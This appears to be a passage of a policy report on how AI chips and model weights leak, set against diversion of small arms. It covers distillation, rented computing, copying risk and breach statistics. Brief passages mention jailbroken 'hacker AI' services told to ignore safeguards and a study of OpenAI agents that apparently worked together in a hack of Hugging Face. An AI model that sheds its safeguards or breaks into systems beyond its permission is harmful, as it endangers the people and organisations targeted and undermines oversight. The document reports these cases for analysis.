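A White House official has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using both routes. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's best model on a large scale. He called this a covert form of technology theft, Caijing reports. He also said that Moonshot had trained its own model on Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, had just come close to the leading American models in several tests.

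Renting chips in Thailand was generally lawful in July, unless the customer was on a blacklist or had lied about its identity. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Neither accusation involves the theft of a chip or a weights file.

The next day, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, credited China's progress in AI to its technological self-reliance and openness to cooperation. He objected to turning trade and technology into political issues. In the remarks Caijing reported, he did not say whether Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's model.

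On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Next Web reported that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to a November 2026 Reuters report. They are right that American developers use it too, but that does not address the complaint that these companies had no permission to use it on these models.

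Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has a reason to prefer its own answer, because the official's gives American work the credit for Chinese success and the other gives it to Chinese engineers.

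Outsiders will find it hard to separate the effects of distillation and rented computing by comparing finished models. If Moonshot did use both distilled answers and rented GB300 chips, either could explain a better model. A proper test would train two copies of the same model with the same computing power, one with the distilled answers and one without. Only the developers have what they need to run it.

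### What each route provides

| What the recipient gets | What it can do | Main limits | Can the supplier cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smuggled chip | Run any program for years | Needs power, space and repairs without official support | No |
| Hours on a rented chip | The same calculations while the contract lasts | Shared capacity and the operator's timetable | Yes, but the renter keeps any model it has trained |
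| A full set of weights | Run the exact model without the developer's filters | Needs suitable chips | No |
| An imitation | Some of the original's skills | Needs a base model and training; skills that nobody asked about may be missing | It can stop new queries but not recall old answers |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes the limits on rented chips. These limits matter less for a customer with a long contract for a whole cluster than for one who rents a few servers for a week at a time. The number of chips also matters. Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one.

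Anyone who wants the exact model, for example to look for weaknesses in it, will value the weights more than an imitation. A company that wants to sell a good model cheaply may find an imitation nearly as useful, and making one carries much less legal risk than breaking in to steal the weights.

### Should these routes count as diversion?

The argument for counting rented computing and distillation as leaks is that export controls are meant to limit what a rival can do with the chips. Tan reports that supporters of cloud controls see no sense in banning the sale of a chip while allowing the sale of its computing power. A government that counted only smuggled hardware could report fewer leaks while Chinese developers trained larger models than ever in Malaysia.

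Counting them would also strengthen the narrower small-arms prediction, that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take (M > T). A data centre that rents out chips without a required licence is an authorised holder misusing them. An account opened under a false name resembles a front company, which also counts as an authorised holder. If a tenth of King's lower figure came from unlicensed rentals, that would be 67,000 H100-equivalents, more than any case in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions except Supermicro and Megaspeed.

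However, most of the renting reported so far was lawful when it happened. Suppose a data centre has rented 2,000 H100s to the same Chinese customer for years and continues without a licence after February 17, 2027. Its service becomes a diversion on that date, though the service itself hasn't changed. A measure of diversion that includes such cases would jump partly because American law changed, and it would be wrong to use that jump as evidence about how chips leak.

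The US government also knew about the rentals and let them continue. Tan suggests possible reasons, including that cloud services show what Chinese companies are working on, bring in revenue for American firms, and can be cut off later. This looks like a policy choice rather than a leak, much like a state lawfully giving away its own rifles.

Distillation is also hard to classify because it produces a new model. If the leak is the use of the teacher model, it counts as misuse. If the leak is the student model, it may be closer to unauthorised production, as when a workshop studies a factory-made rifle and builds a copy. The choice affects the wide prediction, M + T > U, which can hardly fail for chips but could fail for models if each imitation counted as unauthorised production.

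A rental is best counted as misuse only if it broke a rule that applied at the time, and best measured in chip-hours instead of chips. Tencent's 15,000 rented chips would provide about 131 million chip-hours in a year, but they would still be in their owner's data centre. Distillation is better left out of any count of leaked weights, because the weights did not leak. Counted this way, renting and distillation add little support to the small-arms prediction up to November 2026, though they may add more if BIS starts to find large unlicensed rentals.

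### Customer checks, monitoring and bans

Customer checks are the main defence against unlicensed renting, but they are hard to carry out. A cloud company has to find out who ultimately owns its customer, and Tan notes that a customer can hide behind shell companies, disguise its location with a virtual private network or spread its work over several providers. The rule's treatment of linked data centres only partly addresses the use of several providers. Training one large model needs fast connections between the chips, but a company could run many smaller jobs in unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

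Cloud companies will have to do much of the work, because BIS already struggles to enforce the hardware controls. Tan warns that the cost could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, although China currently has few to export. ChinaTalk supports customer checks even without new restrictions, because its estimate of China's computing power is so uncertain that the US government cannot tell how well its existing rules work.

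Monitoring what customers do would catch things an identity check misses, such as a training run that a customer describes as a video recommender. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly to protect privacy, though they are technically able to. They could get some evidence without reading any data, because a training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, while a recommender's load rises and falls with its users.

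It is too early to say how well the November rule works. The first sign of an effect came before BIS issued it, when Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity abroad in case the rules tightened. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) attributes this account to three unnamed people. By December 1, Nvidia had told partners in South-east Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). A suspension slows data-centre growth but doesn't stop existing chips from running.

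For existing services, BIS's stated penalty for data centres that fail to get a licence is "future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but less so to one that has all the chips it needs and a customer committed for seven years.

Developers can counter distillation by limiting how many questions an account may ask, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. Volume alone is a poor signal, because a million questions spread over 10,000 accounts for 30 days come to about three a day for each account, fewer than many ordinary customers ask. Developers therefore have to look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details or questions that follow the same template. This risks banning legitimate companies whose staff all use the same software.

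Banning an account stops further questions from it, but the outsider keeps the answers already collected and may be able to open another account. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of success. A more useful measure would be how much it costs an outsider to collect a given number of good answers, and whether that cost is rising.

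## Where the comparison with guns breaks down

The comparison with guns works better for AI chips than for model weights, mainly because nobody can copy a chip. Once a weights file has leaked, unauthorized copies can multiply without any further theft.

### Copying

Suppose that n holders each have one item, and that each lets it out with probability p in a given year. If the items are guns,

expected loss = n × p.

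At p = 1 in 1,000, roughly the yearly theft rate for civilian guns, 0.1 per cent of the stock leaks each year however many owners there are. A thousand owners would together lose about one gun a year, and ten owners about one a century.

If each holder has a copy of the same model, one leak is enough. The chance that all n holders keep their copies safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

chance that the model escapes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

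| Holders, each with p = 1 in 1,000 | Guns lost per year | Chance that a model escapes within a year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 95% |

Nobody has measured p for weights, and the answer depends heavily on it, so the gun rate is only an illustration. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same expression to work out how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He assumed that each conspirator had about a 4 in a million chance of exposing it in a year, a figure chosen to favour the conspirators. At that rate, there would be roughly a 1 per cent chance each year that any of the 2,000 to 3,000 people at cloud companies whom Habryka worried about would leak a model. But Grimes was modelling people who reveal a secret, which takes only a conversation,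 whereas copying a terabyte of weights takes access and time. On the other hand, a buyer may offer a lot of money for the weights.

The formula assumes that holders leak independently, so a leak at one doesn't make a leak at another more likely. That is doubtful for companies that use the same software and suppliers. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, found that 48 per cent involved a third party, including cases where the attacker used a flaw in a supplier's product.

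In the extreme case, a thousand holders all rely on one program, and the only way for the model to leak is through a flaw in it that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing each year. Either every holder is exposed or none is, and the chance of an escape is 0.1 per cent instead of 63 per cent. For a given p, then, dependence makes an escape less likely. In practice, however, a shared flaw usually adds to the risks that holders already have. If its yearly probability is c,

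chance that the model escapes = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ.

If c is 5 per cent, the risk rises only from 63 to 65 per cent for a thousand holders, but from 1 to 6 per cent for ten. So when only a few companies hold a model, a supplier they share can affect the risk more than anything they do separately.

The same calculation works for a determined attacker. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting the file from one of ten careful holders within the year. Replacing c with 0.2 gives a 21 per cent chance of escape, nearly all of it due to the attacker. About 223 careful holders would produce as much risk as this one attacker, because 0.999²²³ is about 0.8.

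This changes the narrower small-arms prediction, that authorised parties let out more than outsiders take (M > T). If p counts only misuse, then in this example an escape is more likely to come from misuse than from the intruder when more than about 223 parties hold the file, and less likely when fewer do. The prediction could be right for models that developers share widely but wrong for closed ones. The few recorded leaks fit this, since Meta and Mistral had shared their models and NovelAI had not.

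Chips can't be duplicated the way model weights can, so a government that wants to know how much computing power has leaked can add up the missing chips, as it would missing rifles.

### Resale

A thief can sell a rifle or a chip only once, but can sell copies of stolen model weights to any number of buyers, each of whom can resell them. The price falls to nothing once someone posts the weights for free. A buyer will therefore pay much only for weights that nobody else has, and the seller cannot prove that no other copies exist.

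TeamPCP, the hacking group that broke into Mistral in May 2026, offered to sell 450 stolen Mistral code repositories, about 5 gigabytes in all, for around $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. It wanted at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories stolen from GitHub, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The group promised to sell GitHub's code to one buyer and destroy its own copy. In both cases it said it would publish everything if no buyer came forward.

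A buyer would have had only the group's word that it would keep that promise. In September, code that looked a lot like the May material was on sale again, and Mistral denied a second break-in (Amir, 2026, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*). If it was the same code, either the first sale never happened or it did not take the code off the market.

Even TeamPCP's asking price for all of Mistral's repositories was low. A single B300 server sells in China for about $1 million, 40 times as much. Weights might sell for more than code, since a buyer can run them straight away, but no price for them is known.

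No open market in stolen weights has come to light. All four people or groups behind the recorded leaks gave the files away. Criminals do sell other AI products, and these show what buyers are willing to pay for:

- Stolen logins. Google's threat intelligence researchers found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on sale at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.
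- Promotional credit. Sellers collect sign-up bonuses and credits meant for start-ups, then resell the access for a fraction of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*.
- "Hacker AI". The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one such tool, offered on a criminal forum in February 2025, that appeared to be xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its safeguards.

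The third product can be close to fraud. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, reports that researchers examined one service's leaked source code and found an open Mistral model that summarised public articles on cybersecurity and was instructed to pose as an AI without restrictions. The service advertised a virus generator that did not exist. About 200 of its more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

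Cheap access probably leaves little room for a retail trade in stolen weights. A 97 per cent discount cuts a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Someone selling access to a stolen copy of the same model would have to compete with that price while also paying for a server with eight or more accelerators. But some groups avoid the server cost by running their models on companies' hacked servers, according to the same Financial Times report.

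Nobody would advertise a private sale of stolen weights to a government, so the lack of an open market is little evidence about spying. But it does weaken one reason to expect weights to leak the way guns do. The markup on illegal rifles and smuggled servers pays for bribes and false papers, and it lasts because nobody can copy the goods. A markup on stolen weights would last only while the weights stayed secret, so we should expect fewer brokers and more thieves who want to use the model themselves or give it away.

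### Lifespan

Conflict Armament Research found weapons from the 1940s among recently diverted items, but items made since 2010 were the largest group in the cases where it knew the date of manufacture. It knew that date in 616 of the 1,072 cases whose point of diversion it could identify. Items made since 2010 made up 16 per cent of the battlefield captures, or about 50 cases, so armies lose new weapons as well as old ones. But old weapons are still worth taking, unlike old AI chips and model weights.

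Leaked models can lose their value within months. Meta published LLaMA's successor less than five months after the original leaked. Chips stay useful longer, because an H100 will do the same calculations in five years as it does today, though a company trying to train a leading model will want newer chips.

A model's short useful life reduces the total risk of a leak. If ten holders guard a model for two years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 per cent. If they had to guard it for 30 years, as long as a rifle might stay in an armoury, the chance would be about 26 per cent.

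The danger therefore comes early for both chips and weights. Inspecting a chip in its first months is more useful than inspecting it in its fifth year, while an armoury needs checking for as long as it holds guns.

A model's commercial value and its danger do not always decline together. A model that can find flaws in software becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws, but one that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear. A developer has good reason to guard or delete an old checkpoint of the second kind even if no competitor would want it.

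### Few makers and few holders

Many countries make weapons. Conflict Armament Research identified the country of manufacture in 1,043 of its 1,072 cases and found 34 countries in total. By contrast, leading AI accelerators come from a few companies, and a closed frontier model's developer and a few cloud partners normally hold its weights.

Few companies hold the weights of frontier models, which lowers the risk of misuse but makes each company's security more important. A government that improves security at five AI companies may have dealt with most of the places a frontier model could leak from, whereas securing one armoury does little about the world's guns. Attackers can work this out too, and will concentrate on the same few companies.

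A small number of holders also provides little evidence about how often weights leak. Suppose that ten organisations have held frontier weights for three years without a leak, which is 30 holder-years. If each holder has a probability p of a leak each year, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches nearly 10 per cent. The record would thus be compatible with almost perfect security and with an annual leak risk of nearly 10 per cent per holder. At the higher rate, the ten would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak in the next year. Undiscovered thefts would make the record even weaker evidence of security.

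Chip losses are therefore large but infrequent. Imagine 100 buyers with 10,000 chips each, and suppose each buyer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of diverting its whole stock. The expected loss is 10,000 chips a year, but in 37 per cent of years nothing leaks. A government could easily mistake one of those years for a success. Losses from millions of gun owners vary much less from year to year, so a fall in thefts is better evidence that a policy has worked.

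### Recall

A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a hosted model, but a gun manufacturer cannot disable a stolen rifle. Criminals have already adapted. IT之家 reports that some sellers of stolen access guarantee buyers a free replacement login if the developer bans the account. Cutting off access still works better than trying to retrieve a gun, but developers have to do it repeatedly.

Leaked model weights are harder to contain than diverted guns because they can be copied. Police who seize a rifle take it out of circulation, but if they seize a drive holding weights, many other copies may remain. NovelAI's owner could ask GitHub to take down copies, but could not delete those on people's own computers.

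Smuggled chips, much like guns, keep working after they are diverted. The maker can refuse to repair them, but a government that wants them back has to find them. Tracing helps with both chips and guns because it can lead to the rest of a shipment, as it did when Jordan cancelled its remaining deliveries to Peru. Tracing leaked model weights may identify the source and prevent the next leak, but it will not undo the first, so more of the effort for weights has to go into prevention.

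### Battlefield capture

Battlefield capture was the largest category in Conflict Armament Research's data, but there are no similar recorded cases for chips or weights. Data centres are mostly far from wars, and a militia that captured one would struggle to move, power and use its contents.

The absence of capture makes the narrower prediction safer for chips than it is for guns. With the captures included, misuse has to explain at least 58 per cent of the 515 unassigned cases to outnumber theft, even if all 236 state-sponsored cases count as misuse. Without them, if x of the unassigned cases were misuse, the condition is

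236 + x > 515 − x,

which requires only 140 of the unassigned cases, or 27 per cent. If only the 42 apparent breaches of end-user certificates count as misuse, the share needed falls from 77 to 46 per cent. A world of guns without battlefield capture would be more like the one in which chips circulate, and in it misuse might well be the main source.

Network intruders are to weights what attacking fighters are to guns. Both defeat the holder's defences without false papers or an accomplice. The intruder's job is easier in some ways, because it does not require travelling, carrying anything away or revealing that an attack has taken place. The absence of armed capture therefore does not help the prediction for weights.

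Unlike a rifle, an AI system can also act inside its holder's network. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, examined how OpenAI's agents worked together during their hack of Hugging Face.

### Substitutes

Anyone can download the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. People who want a model without safeguards can find many on Hugging Face, which in July 2026 hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, said that open models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, so he has an interest in making the threat sound serious, but the Russian researchers also judged open models comparable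 to closed ones on cybersecurity tasks.

A stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until open models catch up. If that takes six months and the thief needs two months to get the model working, the advantage lasts four months. That is unlikely to justify a difficult break-in for an ordinary criminal, especially one who can buy access to the model for a few dollars. It may justify one for a state that wants to study a rival's best model, or for a developer that could use those months to train its own.

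Substitutes reduce the number of people who would try to steal weights, but probably do little to deter the most capable attackers. If only a few parties hold the weights, those attackers account for most of the risk, so total risk may not fall much. Some of them may prefer to recruit an employee, which would count as misuse, so it is unclear whether substitutes favour M or T.

Chips have fewer good substitutes than guns. Chinese companies can buy domestic accelerators or rent foreign ones, yet Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power came from smuggled chips. The motive to smuggle will remain until domestic factories can make enough chips of similar quality, or legal imports and rentals fill the gap. The substitute for a gun is often an older gun, which may have leaked from someone else's armoury.

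### Better comparisons for weights

Model weights are more like pirated films, trade secrets, classified documents and stolen source code than like guns, because copying them leaves the original in place. Figures exist for some of these, but they differ on who is responsible.

| Record | Insiders' share | Who counts as an insider | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated films, 2002–03 | 77% | Everyone except the final consumer | Counts break-ins before release as insider leaks |
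| US trade secret lawsuits | Over 85% | Employees and business partners | Leaves out thieves whom the owner cannot identify |
| Data breaches, 2024–25 | 12% | Employees, contractors and other staff | Includes many ransomware attacks; misses quiet copying |

The film figures come from *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process* (2003), in which Byers, Cranor and colleagues searched file-sharing networks for pirated copies of 312 popular films and examined 285 copies. They classed 220 as insider leaks, based on signs such as a studio's marking on the picture, a microphone left in shot, or DVD quality before the DVD was on sale. The other 65 came from outsiders or had no clear source.

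One of their examples is very similar to the Miqu leak. An unfinished version of *The Hulk* reached the internet two weeks before the film opened in June 2003. An employee of an advertising firm promoting the film had passed a tape to a friend, who gave it to the man who posted it. He blacked out the security tags, but the studio identified the source from what remained of them.

The method Byers and colleagues used can confuse insiders with outsiders. They treated any copy that appeared before a film's cinema release as an insider leak, so a hacker who stole it from a studio's computers would have counted as an insider. They also noted that some shops sold DVDs early, which would make ordinary customers look like insiders. Conversely, people who copied a DVD they had bought counted as outsiders, although they were authorised to have it. Most of the 285 copies would probably still count as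 misuse under the definitions used for guns and chips.

Film studios in 2003 also had far more holders than an AI developer has. They sent thousands of DVDs to awards voters, and cinemas, factories and shops all had copies. The copying formula suggests that with that many holders, insiders will be the main source of leaks. The same applies to models that developers share with many researchers or customers, but closed frontier weights have far fewer holders.

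*A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* found that the accused was an employee or business partner in over 85 per cent of US federal trade secret cases. This is weak evidence, since a company can sue only someone it can name. It can usually name a former engineer, but rarely a foreign intelligence officer.

Comparing AI models to classified documents exaggerates how easily an insider could take a model. Governments restrict classified documents to people who have passed security checks, but insiders can still leak them. Byers and colleagues mention Robert Hanssen, who passed large amounts of FBI material to Russia despite the bureau's precautions. However, a person can remember a document or carry it out a few pages at a time, which nobody can do with a model made of a trillion numbers.

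Source code is the closest match for a closed model because it is valuable, it sits on a company's network, and the company rarely gives copies to customers. But employees can leak code in small pieces while trying to get their work done, which they could hardly do with weights because the files are larger. Verizon found that source code was the most common type of data employees submitted to outside AI services, often through unauthorised accounts.

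Verizon's breach figures allow a test of the small-arms prediction. Verizon attributes 88 per cent of 22,345 breaches to outsiders and 12 per cent to insiders. In the information sector, which includes software companies, the split is 89 to 11. If weights leak the way other company data does, M is not greater than T, and outsiders take about seven times as much as authorised parties let out.

Verizon's insider and outsider categories match misuse and theft fairly well. It counts contractors as insiders, as they should be for this purpose, and former employees as outsiders, since they no longer have permission. But many of its insider cases are honest mistakes, and deliberate abuse of access makes up only 3 per cent of breaches. Public administration has the highest insider share of any sector, at 44 per cent, and much of that comes from officials sending letters and emails to the wrong people.

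Ransomware makes outsiders look more important than they would be in leaks of model weights. It accounts for 48 per cent of the breaches, and the criminals behind it attack all sorts of companies and then reveal themselves to demand payment. If outsiders carried out all of those attacks, removing them leaves 40 percentage points for outsiders and 12 for insiders, so outsiders are still responsible for 77 per cent of the remaining breaches.

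Insiders who copy files quietly are also less likely to be caught than attackers who break in. With ransomware removed, misuse would overtake theft only if companies had missed more than 28 points of insider breaches, or over two for every one they found, and had missed no break-ins. That is possible, but spies who break in also try to stay hidden. Based on the breach data, theft by outsiders is the better guess for closed frontier weights.
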